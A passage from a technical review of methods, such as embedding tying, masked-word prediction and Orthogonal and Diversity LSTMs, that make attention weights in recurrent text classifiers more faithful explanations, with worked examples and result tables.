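The token-level logit is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, which gives a probability of 0.83, so the state at "film" looks clearly positive. The embedding alone would give a logit of 0.2 and a probability of 0.55.

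The task gradient is (0.8 − 1) × 0.1 × (2, 0) = (−0.04, 0). The penalty gradient is (2/10) × (0.7, −0.6) = (0.14, −0.12). They add up to (0.10, −0.12). Moving the state against this sum, with a step size of 1 for simplicity, gives

h_t = (0.8, 0.3) − (0.10, −0.12) = (0.70, 0.42)

The squared distance from the embedding falls from 0.85 to 0.59, and the token-level probability falls from 0.83 to 0.80. Without the penalty, the same step would have moved the state to (0.84, 0.3) and made "film" look even more positive.

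If ŷ stayed at 0.8, further steps would bring the state to (0.3, 0.9). The second entry returns to its value in the embedding because the classifier ignores it. The first stops 0.2 short, where the gradients of the penalty and the task loss cancel, and the token-level probability is 0.65. With an attention weight of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the state would settle at (0.7, 0.9), three times as far from the embedding. With δ = 10 and the original attention weight, it would settle at (0.12, 0.9), very close to the embedding.

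This also suggests why tying hidden states to word embeddings should make predictions more sensitive to changes in the attention weights. The penalty moves every hidden state towards its word's embedding, while the task loss affects each hidden state in proportion to the attention it receives. The hidden states of words with little attention therefore end up near their embeddings, and shifting attention to those words after training should make the prediction less confident.

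### Other norms

Tutek also tried a penalty on the L1 norm, which sums the absolute differences instead of their squares, and a mixture of the L1 and L2 penalties. He took the idea from regression, where ridge, LASSO and ElasticNet use the same three penalties to keep coefficients small.

The L1 penalty pulls every entry toward the embedding with the same force, δ/T, regardless of distance. In the example, this force is 0.1 and the task pushes the first entry away with a force of only 0.04, so the state returns exactly to the embedding. With an attention weight of 0.3, the push is 0.12 and the state can move away. The pull stays at 0.1 as the state moves, so the state keeps going until ŷ reaches about 0.83, where the push has dropped to 0.1, or until the state reaches the limit of the LSTM's output range.

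The L1 penalty should leave most states at their embeddings and let a few move a long way, while the squared (L2) penalty lets many states move a little. The first pattern seems better for a heatmap, because small movements at hundreds of neutral words could together determine a prediction. In the mixture, the L1 part removes small deviations and the L2 part limits large ones. The difference may be much less clear in practice, because an LSTM cannot copy its input perfectly. In Tutek's tests, all three versions directed similar amounts of attention to sentiment words.

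### Predicting hidden-out words

The masked language modelling (MLM) regulariser gives the LSTM a second task, which is to recover words that have been hidden from it. Each training step adds the following to ordinary classification:

1. Select each word of the text with a probability of 15%. In the standard recipe, which Voita and colleagues also used, a mask symbol replaces 80% of the selected words, random words replace another 10%, and the last 10% stay unchanged.
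2. Run the altered text through the same embedding table and the same LSTM. This produces a second set of hidden states, ĥ_t.
3. At each selected position, score every word v in the vocabulary by e_v · ĥ_t and turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax.
4. Compute the cross-entropy loss for the original words, multiply it by a weight η, and add it to the classification loss from the unaltered text.

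The total loss is

L = L_task + η L_MLM

The third step uses the embedding table as the decoder, the component that predicts a word from a hidden state. This is weight tying in the older sense. Tutek describes it as a nearest-neighbour search over the embeddings, with closeness measured by the dot product. But the dot product also depends on the embedding's length. For the state (0.5, 0.5), the embedding (2, 0) scores 1, while an embedding identical to the state scores only 0.5. The hidden state therefore only needs a larger dot product with its word's embedding than with the others, even if it isn't close to that embedding. This is a looser requirement than the tying penalty imposes.

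Tutek and Šnajder freeze the shared table during training because they were concerned that the model might otherwise find a solution that doesn't require it to retain information from the input. A separate trainable decoder could learn to predict words from hidden states that bear little resemblance to the embeddings. If the shared table were trainable, the model could lower its loss by changing the embeddings, for example by giving frequent words long vectors that score well with almost any hidden state. With the table frozen, the model can lower the masked-word loss only by changing the LSTM.

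Freezing the embeddings matters for tying as well. The penalty pulls e_t towards h_t as strongly as it pulls h_t towards e_t, so trainable embeddings could move towards the hidden states. In the extreme case, every embedding and hidden state could shrink to zero. The penalty would then be zero, but no hidden state would contain any information about its word. Freezing the embeddings prevents this, whereas the task loss would only discourage it.

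It is less obvious that predicting masked words makes a hidden state retain its own word. At 90% of the selected positions, the original word is absent from the input, and the LSTM has to infer it from the neighbouring words. This trains the LSTM to move information between positions, which is how leakage occurs. It is trained to reproduce a visible word at only 1.5% of all positions. It still has some incentive to copy, because when a selected position contains an ordinary word instead of the mask token, that word is correct about half the time. The task also helps indirectly, since the LSTM can't guess a missing word well unless it has kept details of the words around it.

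Tutek and Šnajder took the idea from an experiment on transformers. In a transformer trained to predict masked words, Voita and colleagues found that information about the input word declined through the lower layers and recovered in the top two. They describe this as encoding the context and then reconstructing the word. Most of Tutek and Šnajder's LSTMs had a single layer, so they had no later layer to reconstruct a word lost in an earlier one. The transformer result was a reason to try the method, but weak evidence that it would work in an LSTM.

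### Settings and practical constraints

The studies searched over different penalty strengths:

| | Tutek and Šnajder | Tutek | Jukić and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying norm | L2 | L1, L2, mixed | L2 |
| Values of δ | 1, 10, 20, 30 | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 20, 30 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1, 5, 10, 20 |
| Values of η | 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 5 | 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 5 | – |
| Networks | LSTM | plain recurrent network, GRU, LSTM | LSTM, DistilBERT |

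Tying, the residual connection and the shared decoder all require the hidden state to be the same size as the embedding. Earlier studies had used 128 entries for each direction of the LSTM, or 256 in total, which Tutek and Šnajder increased to 150 per direction to match their 300-entry embeddings. The left-to-right network therefore has to reproduce one half of each embedding and the right-to-left network the other half. A trainable matrix between the hidden state and the embedding would remove the size requirement but, like a trainable decoder, it could extract the word from one part of the hidden state while the classifier used another.

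A value of δ is hard to interpret without the code that computed the penalty. If one program sums the squared differences over the 300 entries of the hidden state and another averages them, the same δ is 300 times stronger in the first. With the sum, if each entry differs from the embedding by 0.1, the squared distance is 3 and δ = 10 gives a penalty of 30, compared with a task loss of 0.69 for a classifier that always predicts a probability of 0.5. Jukić and colleagues chose the strongest penalty that kept F1 on validation data within 3 points of the base model. For the BiLSTM this was 0.5 on SST and 1 on their other three datasets, though they tried values up to 20. Tutek and Šnajder found that values between 10 and 30 worked best. The two groups may have scaled the penalty differently.

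According to Tutek, longer texts need weaker penalties. For the MLM regulariser, this is because longer texts have more masked words to predict. At a masking rate of 15%, the model has to predict about 3 words in an average SST sentence and about 290 in an average Anemia summary. An untrained model that assigns equal probability to 20,000 words has a loss of 9.9 per masked word, 14 times the loss of a classifier that always outputs 0.5. If these losses are summed, masked-word prediction would outweigh classification on long texts unless η were small. It is less clear why tying should need a smaller δ, because dividing by T already adjusts for length.

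Dot-product attention tends to settle on uniform weights, and shuffling uniform weights changes nothing. As a result, the penalties at first looked ineffective with dot-product attention. In Tutek and Šnajder's early experiments, replacing the attention weights changed the regularised models' F1 scores only when they used additive attention.

The experiments used PyTorch, which by default draws each entry of a 300-entry query from the range −0.058 to 0.058. The attention score is also divided by √300, or about 17. If the entries of the hidden states are typically around 0.3, the scores of different words start out only about 0.01 apart, and the attention weights differ by about 1%. Drawing the query's entries from a standard normal distribution solved the problem, and makes the initial differences 30 times larger.

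Tutek and Šnajder suspect that the small starting values made the weights too similar to distinguish from uniform ones. This explains the flat start, but not why training didn't correct it. The derivative of the final logit with respect to the attention score u_t is

α_t (ℓ_t − Σ_k α_k ℓ_k)

which is zero if all the token-level logits are equal. One possibility is that, while attention is still flat, the LSTM spreads the evidence across all its hidden states. Once their token-level logits are similar, the model gains almost nothing by attending to one word more than another. Tying should work against this, but the dot-product models stayed uniform even with the penalties, so the small query was probably an obstacle in its own right.

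### How much context to allow

If δ is zero, the tied model is the base model. If δ is extremely large and the LSTM can satisfy the penalty, every hidden state becomes its word's embedding, and the final logit is

Σ_t α_t (w · e_t + b)

The attention scores also depend on the hidden states, so each word's score is now the same in every text. The model therefore ignores word order and must give "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" the same prediction, because they contain the same words. A heatmap would attach each weight to the right word, but the LSTM would contribute nothing.

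Between these extremes, we can split the token-level logit into a part from the word and a part from everything else:

ℓ_t = (w · e_t + b) + w · (h_t − e_t)

When "good" follows "not", the second part has to outweigh the first. Suppose that the embedding of "good" gives a logit of 2, that the phrase needs a logit of −2, and that w has length 4. The hidden state must then move a distance of at least 1 from the embedding, which adds δ/17 to the loss in a sentence of 17 words. If "good" has all the attention, the move reduces the task loss from 2.13 to 0.13. At δ = 1 the added penalty is only 0.06, but at δ = 30 it is 1.76, nearly as large as the reduction in task loss. Above δ = 34, a full reversal would increase the total loss. Making the state at a neutral word such as "Paris" reflect the sentiment of the whole sentence would add a similar penalty, and there is little benefit in doing this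 at every position if the states at one or two words are enough for the prediction.

With tying, the LSTM can still remember context, because the penalty applies to the hidden state h_t and not to the memory cell c_t. By nearly closing the output gate for an entry, the LSTM can keep information about "not" in the memory cell and out of the hidden state. The penalty for that entry then comes only from failing to reproduce its value in the current embedding, and is small if that value is close to zero. The information can reappear in the hidden state at "good", where it is useful.

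Even a small distance between h_t and e_t can have a large influence on the prediction. A shift of 0.1 along w changes the token-level logit by 0.4 if w has length 4, but by 2 if w has length 20. A longer w usually magnifies the contribution of the embeddings too, unless they hardly vary in its direction. The LSTM could use such a direction to carry the sentiment of the whole text while copying the rest of each embedding faithfully. Tying is therefore a more direct remedy for blockage than for leakage. Comparing w · (h_t − e_t) with w · e_t in a trained model would show how much of each token-level logit comes from beyond the word itself.

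Researchers usually choose δ by classification performance, which may not reveal how much context the model has lost. On IMDB, Wiegreffe and Pinter's word-by-word network scored only 1.4 points below the full LSTM, so a researcher who accepts a 3-point loss could choose a model that hardly uses context. A test set with many phrases like "not good" and "not bad" would be a better check on whether the penalty is too strong.

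## Measured effects of tying and masked-word prediction

If tying and the MLM regulariser make hidden states represent their words, a trained model's predictions should depend more on its attention weights. Tutek and Šnajder tested this in 2020 by replacing the learned weights after training with either uniform weights or a random shuffle of the learned ones, and measuring how much F1 fell. They trained each version of the bidirectional LSTM five times with additive attention and five times with dot-product attention, and averaged the scores.

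Each cell below lists four models in the same order: base, concatenation, tying and MLM. F1 is in percent.

| Dataset and attention | F1 with learned weights | Points lost with uniform weights | Points lost with shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, additive | 84.2 / 83.7 / 83.5 / 82.8 | 2.8 / 1.9 / 7.0 / 5.9 | 5.0 / 4.7 / 18.0 / 15.6 |
| SST, dot-product | 84.3 / 84.1 / 83.5 / 82.7 | 2.6 / 3.4 / 9.9 / 3.0 | 6.5 / 7.4 / 20.0 / 5.4 |
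| AG News, additive | 95.9 / 95.9 / 95.0 / 95.2 | 2.3 / 1.5 / 3.3 / 1.5 | 3.9 / 2.6 / 14.6 / 6.6 |
| AG News, dot-product | 95.9 / 96.1 / 95.4 / 95.4 | 2.3 / 1.9 / 3.0 / 2.0 | 3.8 / 3.0 / 12.2 / 5.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups, additive | 90.9 / 91.3 / 91.4 / 91.5 | 9.8 / 25.0 / 39.7 / 76.3 | 14.1 / 28.2 / 43.2 / 66.0 |
| 20 Newsgroups, dot-product | 91.1 / 91.0 / 90.9 / 89.1 | 35.2 / 40.4 / 37.0 / 79.6 | 36.8 / 37.1 / 42.8 / 72.8 |
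| IMDB, additive | 88.3 / 88.3 / 87.1 / 87.5 | 10.0 / 10.2 / 56.2 / 22.8 | 13.4 / 14.0 / 43.3 / 26.5 |
| IMDB, dot-product | 88.2 / 87.9 / 87.2 / 87.8 | 18.6 / 17.2 / 57.7 / 15.3 | 22.9 / 20.8 / 45.3 / 18.5 |
| Anemia, additive | 92.4 / 92.8 / 91.3 / 89.7 | 21.6 / 19.3 / 31.4 / 35.0 | 22.4 / 22.2 / 27.6 / 37.7 |
| Anemia, dot-product | 92.7 / 92.4 / 91.0 / 90.7 | 10.2 / 15.2 / 91.0 / 37.8 | 14.4 / 17.2 / 59.7 / 33.9 |

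The table leaves out Diabetes, where so few words identify the patients with the disease that every replacement reduced F1 to 0.

Tying made the model more fragile in all 20 comparisons with the base model. With additive attention on IMDB, uniform weights lowered the base model's score by 10.0 points and the tied model's by 56.2. On SST, the drops were 2.8 and 7.0 points. The tied models lost about 20 points more than the base models on average, but a few very large differences account for much of that, and in half of the comparisons the extra loss was under 11 points. On 20 Newsgroups with dot-product attention, the base model was already so fragile that tying increased the drop only from 35.2 to 37.0 points.

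The MLM regulariser had less consistent effects. It made the model more fragile in 15 of the 20 comparisons, and on 20 Newsgroups it had a much larger effect than tying. But on IMDB with dot-product attention, the MLM model was less fragile than the base model, losing 15.3 points instead of 18.6 with uniform weights and 18.5 instead of 22.9 with shuffled ones. With additive attention on the same dataset, it was roughly twice as fragile as the base model. It isn't clear why the attention formula matters so much.

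Neither penalty reduced performance much. With the learned weights, F1 fell by an average of 0.8 points with tying and a little over 1 point with the MLM regulariser. Both had their largest drop on Anemia, 1.7 points for tying and 2.7 for the MLM regulariser. Concatenation reduced performance by almost nothing. On 20 Newsgroups with additive attention, both penalised models scored slightly higher than the base model, but the test set has only 382 posts, so a difference of half a point amounts to roughly two posts.

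On IMDB, however, tying lowers performance by 1.2 points with additive attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter saw a similar drop there, 1.4 points, when they processed each word separately, so the tied model may be making little use of context.

### Why the losses vary so much

The F1 scores appear to cover only the positive class, because a score averaged over both classes would reach 0 only if every prediction were wrong. A model that labels every text negative therefore scores 0, while one that labels every text positive scores about 67 on a balanced dataset such as IMDB. Both models are equally useless, but from a starting F1 of 87, the drop is 87 points for the first and only 20 for the second.

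With uniform weights, the tied model's average F1 on IMDB was 30.9, well below the 50 expected from random guessing. In at least some of the five runs, then, it labelled many positive reviews as negative. That average could come from five similar runs or from a mix of runs near 0 and near 67.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that tying has worked well, so that words expressing a positive opinion have a token-level logit of 3 and all other words have a logit of −0.1. In a 17-word sentence with two positive words, uniform weights give

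(2 × 3 − 15 × 0.1)/17 = 0.26

which is a probability of 0.57, so the model still classifies the sentence as positive. In a 234-word review with five positive words, they give

(5 × 3 − 229 × 0.1)/234 = −0.03

The probability is now 0.49, so the review counts as negative. If the neutral words had a logit of +0.1, the probability would be 0.54 and F1 would not drop. In long texts, how much F1 drops can therefore depend on whether the neutral words' logits are positive or negative. This may be why the tied model lost 31.4 F1 points on Anemia with additive attention but all 91.0 with dot-product attention.

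Replacing the attention weights had the least effect on SST and AG News, which have the shortest texts. Tutek found the same pattern in his thesis, whatever the strength of the penalty, and doesn't think it means that the penalties failed on these datasets. Text length explains the pattern because uniform weights give each word in a text of T words a weight of 1/T. The decisive words therefore lose influence in longer texts unless their number grows in proportion to the length.

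For short texts, shuffling the attention weights is a more sensitive test than making them uniform. On SST with additive attention, the tied model lost 18.0 points with shuffled weights and 7.0 with uniform ones. With uniform weights, a decisive word in a 17-word sentence still gets about 6% of the attention. Shuffling often gives the largest weight to a neutral word, and the prediction may then depend on which class that word's hidden state happens to favour.

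### Keeping the word is not enough

Tutek and Šnajder also measured whether the penalties changed the hidden states as intended. Each cell below gives the mutual information between embeddings and hidden states for the most frequent words, followed by the average token-level probability in correctly classified texts. All models use additive attention. Higher mutual information means that hidden states retain more information about their own words. A token-level probability near 0.5 means that the average word by itself hardly favours either class.

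| Dataset | Base | Residual | Tying | MLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 2.324 / 0.712 | 5.062 / 0.685 | 4.870 / 0.586 | 3.662 / 0.630 |
| AG News | 1.940 / 0.887 | 5.467 / 0.822 | 4.075 / 0.615 | 3.845 / 0.695 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1.566 / 0.811 | 4.345 / 0.551 | 3.985 / 0.577 | 3.677 / 0.514 |
| IMDB | 2.455 / 0.625 | 4.998 / 0.609 | 5.186 / 0.533 | 3.728 / 0.562 |
| Anemia | 3.711 / 0.568 | 5.253 / 0.547 | 4.239 / 0.531 | 4.016 / 0.515 |

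Both penalties raised mutual information on every dataset, and tying always raised it more. On SST, it rose from 2.324 in the base model to 4.870 with tying. The random sample of words, which includes less common ones, gave similar results (2.435 and 4.216 on SST). The penalties also brought the average token-level probability closer to 0.5. On AG News, it fell from 0.887 to 0.615 with tying, so the hidden states of ordinary words in a news story indicated its category less strongly.

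An average of 0.615 still favours the correct class, which helps explain why the tied model's score on AG News fell by only 3.3 points with uniform weights. On 20 Newsgroups with dot-product attention, the MLM model's average was 0.482. The average word slightly favoured the wrong class, so the model had to give more weight to the words that supported the right one. Making the weights uniform lowered its score by 79.6 points.

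The residual model, which adds each word's embedding to its hidden state, is the most informative comparison. It retained about as much information about words as the tied model on SST, 20 Newsgroups and IMDB, and more on AG News and Anemia. If retention were enough to make predictions depend on attention, changing the attention weights should lower the residual model's F1 at least as much as the tied model's. Tutek and Šnajder omitted the residual model's F1 scores for lack of space, but describe them as consistently comparable to the concatenation model's, which were usually close to the base model's. On IMDB with additive attention, for example, uniform weights lowered F1 by 10.2 points in the concatenation model and 10.0 in the base model.

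The token-level probabilities support the same conclusion without relying on that comparison. On AG News, the residual model had the highest mutual information in the table, 5.467, but its average token-level probability was 0.822, much closer to the base model's 0.887 than to the tied model's 0.615. Each hidden state carried a lot of information about its own word but still predicted the category of the whole story. Retaining information about the word is therefore not enough to couple attention to the prediction, because the LSTM's contribution to the hidden state can still outweigh the embedding's.

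20 Newsgroups with additive attention is an exception. There, the residual model's average token-level probability was 0.551, even closer to 0.5 than the tied model's. With concatenation, switching to uniform weights lowered performance by 25.0 points, up from 9.8. So adding the embedding sometimes reduces leakage, though not reliably.

Tutek and Šnajder don't report mutual information for the concatenation model, on the grounds that its hidden states are larger than the embeddings. Their method doesn't seem to require equal sizes, since it clusters the hidden states and embeddings separately and compares only the cluster labels. A value for concatenation would have made the comparison with fragility more direct.

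### Other recurrent networks and the Brier score

In 2022, Tutek and Šnajder extended the experiments to plain recurrent networks and GRUs as well as LSTMs, with one to three layers of each. They also added a second measure of fragility, because F1 changes only when the predicted class changes. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of the positive class and the correct label:

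BS = (1/N) Σ_i (ŷ_i − y_i)²

where N is the number of test texts and y_i is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one. A perfect model scores 0, one that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.25, and one that is certain and wrong every time scores 1.

In the earlier example of three words with token-level logits of 0, 2.7 and 0, the learned weights gave a probability of 0.90, uniform weights gave 0.71, and weights that favoured the first word gave 0.57. If the text is positive, all three predictions are correct and F1 doesn't change, but the text's contribution to the Brier score rises from 0.01 to 0.08 and then to 0.18.

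The Brier score also avoids the problem with neutral words in long texts. On a balanced dataset, F1 is 0 if replacing the weights moves every prediction to 0.49, but about 67% if it moves them all to 0.51. The Brier score is 0.25 in both cases, which better reflects how little the two models differ.

Tutek reports that, averaged over all datasets and types of model, regularisation lowered F1 by 0.14 when measured after the weights were changed, and raised the Brier score by 0.07. The abstract of the 2022 article gives the same figures but attributes them specifically to tying. An increase of 0.07 is moderate; for a single positive text, it would mean a fall in the predicted probability from 0.90 to about 0.72.

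Concatenation did little to increase fragility in LSTMs and GRUs, the networks with the most leakage. Tutek also found that the MLM regulariser affected fragility somewhat less than the other penalties did. Tying consistently raised mutual information, with very little variation between runs, while the MLM regulariser's improvements were inconsistent and varied a lot. The 2020 results were more favourable to the MLM regulariser, which raised mutual information on all five datasets.

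Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder later chose tying over the MLM regulariser for their study of saliency methods, citing its greater efficiency and stability. In the BiLSTM, tying raised the average agreement between saliency methods (Kendall's τ) from 0.50 to 0.68 on SST and from 0.47 to 0.60 on IMDB. In the transformer DistilBERT, it raised the average on SST from 0.15 to 0.33. This suggests that tying changes the model in ways that matter beyond attention, although two of the three researchers had developed the method.

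### Deeper networks

In a preliminary test of depth, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) trained LSTMs with two and three layers using the best settings for single-layer LSTMs. The table shows how many points of F1 each model lost with uniform weights at one, two and three layers.

| Dataset | Base | Concatenation | Tying | MLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 2.8 / 1.0 / 0.7 | 1.9 / 0.8 / 1.3 | 7.0 / 3.7 / 2.7 | 5.9 / 3.8 / 7.3 |
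| AG News | 2.3 / 0.3 / 0.0 | 1.5 / 1.4 / 1.0 | 3.3 / 3.7 / 2.0 | 1.5 / 1.6 / 13.2 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 9.8 / 0.9 / 0.0 | 25.0 / 6.3 / 30.2 | 39.7 / 17.5 / 30.3 | 76.3 / 31.6 / 17.9 |
| IMDB | 10.0 / 3.1 / 1.2 | 10.2 / 7.2 / 5.7 | 56.2 / 51.2 / 7.6 | 22.8 / 14.5 / 87.1 |

The base model became less fragile with every added layer on all four datasets. With three layers, uniform attention weights lowered its score by at most 1.2 points, so its attention heatmaps had almost no bearing on which class it predicted. The extra layers did little for performance. F1 stayed at 84.2 on SST and rose only from 88.3 to 88.5 on IMDB.

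Replacing the three-layer base model's attention weights with uniform or shuffled ones did not change its F1 on 20 Newsgroups. Either its hidden states all led to the same prediction, or its learned weights were already uniform.

The penalties also tended to have less effect in deeper networks, but not consistently. On IMDB, the tied model's loss fell from 51.2 points with two layers to 7.6 with three, while the MLM model's rose from 14.5 to 87.1, which took its F1 to 0. Tutek and Šnajder call these results far from conclusive and advise caution until someone studies them more carefully. The penalty strengths came from single-layer networks, so they may have been wrong for deeper ones. The steady decline in the base model is easier to trust because that model has no penalty to tune.

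### Imitating the models with different attention

Replacing the weights after training does not show whether another trained model could reach the same predictions with different attention. Tutek and Šnajder therefore repeated Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment, training new models to imitate an existing model's predictions while making their attention as different as possible from that model's. As attention diverged, predictions generally changed more for the MLM model than for the base model, except at one outlying point on Diabetes. The other regularised models gave comparable results.

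This agrees with the F1 results, but Tutek and Šnajder had doubts about the experiment and included it mainly for completeness. An imitator learns from another model's predictions instead of the correct labels, so it has to reproduce that model's mistakes. They suspected that this pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and so towards similar attention, making alternative attention look rarer than it is. This suspicion may be overstated, because Wiegreffe and Pinter's imitators also had to copy mistakes and still learned very different attention on IMDB. Tutek and Šnajder were also concerned that they couldn't tell good alternative explanations from bad ones, a doubt that is harder to answer without labels for which words are relevant.

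### Attention on sentiment words

As a rough substitute for such labels in the two sentiment datasets, Tutek used a lexicon of 6,800 English words that express positive or negative sentiment. He added up the attention each model assigned to these words and averaged the results over five random seeds, the three types of recurrent network, and one to three layers.

The published figures need converting. In the base model on SST, positive words receive 3.970, negative words 3.980 and other words 23.944, although the attention weights in a single text sum to 1. The three figures add up to 31.894, apparently because the program summed the weights over each batch of 32 texts. The SST test set has 1,818 sentences, which make 57 batches with an average of 31.895 sentences each, so this explanation fits almost exactly. Dividing by the total gives the share of attention on lexicon words:

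| Model | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 25% | 26% |
| Concatenation | 34% | 38% |
| L1 tying | 38% | 45% |
| L2 tying | 38% | 46% |
| Mixed L1 and L2 tying | 38% | 45% |
| MLM | 32% | 46% |

L2 tying raised the share by about half on SST and three quarters on IMDB. The 2022 article reports an average relative increase of 53.6% from tying. The MLM regulariser did about as well as tying on IMDB but worse on SST, where nearly all of its gain came from positive words.

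These figures measure plausibility, which is whether attention falls on words that a person would expect to matter for sentiment. Attention could fall on those words even if the model's predictions didn't depend on the attention weights. This may be true of the concatenation models. They placed noticeably more attention on lexicon words than the base models did, but in LSTMs and GRUs their predictions usually remained insensitive to the weights.

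The lexicon is also an imperfect guide to plausibility. Tutek acknowledges that it isn't exhaustive and thinks much of the attention on supposedly neutral words goes to terms specific to films. Attention to "not" in "not good" gets no credit, even though that word reverses the meaning. Without knowing what share of each dataset's words are in the lexicon, we can't tell how much better the base model's 25% is than spreading attention evenly.

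The low share in the base model is consistent with other findings. In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that attention in recurrent encoders is hardly plausible as an explanation because it spreads over the input. They ask whether such an explanation helps ordinary people understand and accept a model's output, which a word list cannot measure.

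A word can also carry strong sentiment and still lead the model to the wrong label. One SST sentence addresses viewers who like "difficult" films. According to Tutek, every version of the model classified it as negative solely because of the word "difficult", which he presents as a failure to understand a simple nuance. A heatmap that highlighted "difficult" would presumably score well on the lexicon test. It might well be faithful too, and a developer could use it to find the mistake.

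## Penalties that keep hidden states apart from one another

Tying separates hidden states indirectly, by pulling each one towards a different word's embedding. Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) found that an LSTM's hidden states tend to point in similar directions, and tried to spread them out directly. Their Orthogonal LSTM changes the network's equations, and their Diversity LSTM adds a penalty to the training loss.

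### Removing the shared direction

The Orthogonal LSTM computes its gates and memory in the usual way, which gives a provisional hidden state ĥ_t. Let p_t = h_1 + … + h_{t−1} be the sum of the earlier hidden states. The network subtracts the part of ĥ_t that points along p_t:

h_t = ĥ_t − [(ĥ_t · p_t) / (p_t · p_t)] p_t

The result is orthogonal to p_t, and therefore to the mean of the earlier states, which points in the same direction. The subtraction leaves the memory cell unchanged, so the network can still retain context. Because the subtraction is part of the network, it also happens when the trained model classifies new texts, whereas a penalty applies only in training. Three of the same researchers had used a similar step in *Diversity driven Attention Model for Query-based Abstractive Summarization* (2017) to stop a summariser from repeating phrases.

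Here is the calculation for three words, with invented two-entry states:

| Word | Provisional state | Sum of earlier states | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant | (0.5, 0) | – | (0.5, 0) |
| moving | (0.6, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
| superb | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.3, −0.3) |

For "superb", both dot products in the formula are 0.5, so the network subtracts all of the vector (0.5, 0.5). Conicity, the average cosine between the states and their mean, falls from 0.96 for the provisional states to 0.58 for the final ones.

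*Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), a survey, describes this as the Gram–Schmidt process, but it is only one Gram–Schmidt step per word. The full process would make each state perpendicular to every earlier state, whereas the final state at "superb" is at 45° to the one at "brilliant". It would also fail on long texts. Mohankumar and colleagues' hidden states have 256 entries, so at most 256 states can be mutually perpendicular, but an average Anemia summary has about 2,000 words.

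The step can also remove real evidence. If the classifier weights are (4, 0) and b is zero, the provisional token-level logits are 2, 2.4 and 3.2, and the final ones are 2, 0 and 1.2. The drop in the last two logits would be a useful reduction in leakage if the words were "of" and "the". But they are "moving" and "superb", which are positive words themselves, and the formula treats both cases the same way.

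### Penalising conicity

The Diversity LSTM is an ordinary LSTM trained with the loss

L = L_task + λ conicity(H)

where H is the set of hidden states that receive attention. The published formula uses minus the probability of the correct class as the task loss, while the slides by Mohankumar and colleagues give it as cross-entropy. They set λ to 0.1 for SNLI, 0.2 for the CNN questions and 0.5 for everything else. Conicity is never more than 1, so the penalty never exceeds λ, and its scale doesn't depend on the size of the hidden state.

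If all the hidden states have the same length r, then

conicity(H) = ‖h̄‖ / r

where h̄ is their mean. The penalty therefore rewards states that cancel out when averaged. They don't all have to be different from one another. In a nine-word sentence, five states could equal some vector v and the other four −v, and conicity would be only 1/9, or 0.11. Yet the sentence would contain just two distinct hidden states.

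Some cancellation seems to happen in practice. On the Quora question pairs, the Diversity LSTM's hidden states have a conicity of 0.04, compared with 0.30 for vectors with random directions.

### Accuracy and conicity

Mohankumar and colleagues trained single-layer, left-to-right LSTMs with additive attention, so the recurrence could add information to a word's hidden state only from earlier words, unlike in the bidirectional models. For both accuracy (in percent) and conicity, the table lists values for the base model, Diversity LSTM and Orthogonal LSTM, in that order. The per-word model has attention but no recurrence.

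| Dataset | Accuracy | Accuracy of per-word model | Conicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.8 / 80.0 / 80.1 | 80.1 | 0.68 / 0.20 / 0.28 |
| IMDB | 89.5 / 88.5 / 88.7 | 88.3 | 0.69 / 0.08 / 0.18 |
| Yelp | 95.6 / 95.4 / 96.0 | 92.9 | 0.53 / 0.06 / 0.18 |
| Amazon | 93.7 / 92.9 / 93.0 | 87.9 | 0.50 / 0.05 / 0.16 |
| Anemia | 88.5 / 90.1 / 90.2 | 88.3 | 0.46 / 0.09 / 0.12 |
| Diabetes | 92.3 / 92.0 / 87.1 | 85.4 | 0.61 / 0.08 / 0.12 |
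| 20 Newsgroups | 93.6 / 91.0 / 92.2 | 87.7 | 0.77 / 0.15 / 0.23 |
| Drug reaction tweets | 87.0 / 87.0 / 83.2 | 80.6 | 0.77 / 0.24 / 0.27 |
| SNLI | 78.2 / 77.0 / 76.5 | 75.4 | 0.56 / 0.12 / 0.27 |
| Quora | 78.7 / 78.4 / 78.6 | 77.8 | 0.59 / 0.04 / 0.33 |
| bAbI, one supporting fact | 99.1 / 100.0 / 99.9 | 42.0 | 0.56 / 0.07 / 0.22 |
| bAbI, two facts | 40.1 / 40.2 / 56.1 | 33.2 | 0.48 / 0.05 / 0.21 |
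| bAbI, three facts | 47.7 / 50.9 / 51.2 | 31.6 | 0.43 / 0.10 / 0.12 |
| CNN questions | 63.1 / 58.2 / 54.3 | 37.4 | 0.45 / 0.06 / 0.07 |

Both methods greatly reduced conicity on every dataset, and accuracy changed by less than 3 points on most of them. Accuracy fell most clearly on the CNN questions, by 4.9 points for the Diversity LSTM and 8.8 for the Orthogonal LSTM. The Orthogonal LSTM also lost 5.3 points on Diabetes, which is a larger loss than it sounds because a model that never predicts diabetes would be right for about 83% of the patients in the training data. But the Orthogonal LSTM gained 16 points on the bAbI questions that need two supporting facts.

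Mohankumar and colleagues say that the Orthogonal and Diversity LSTMs both did significantly better than the per-word model, especially on question answering. But on SST, the per-word model was as accurate as the Orthogonal LSTM and marginally more accurate than the Diversity LSTM, and on IMDB it was within half a point of both. The results on these two sentiment datasets therefore don't show that the modified LSTMs still make much use of context. The Diversity LSTM clearly does on Amazon reviews and the tweets, where it was at least 5 points ahead of the per-word model.

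### Erasing and shuffling the weights

Mohankumar and colleagues repeated Serrano and Smith's erasure test, removing hidden states from highest attention to lowest until the model's decision changed. In the base model, they had to remove a large fraction of the states on several datasets. In both modified models, the decision changed much sooner. They reported this result only in plots, without giving the numerical values.

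There were two exceptions. Changing a decision about whether two questions were paraphrases still took many removals, which Mohankumar and colleagues attribute to the need to compare whole sentences. In question answering, the base model's decision already changed after few removals, because its attention tended to fall on the answer itself, and the model couldn't give an answer whose hidden state had been removed.

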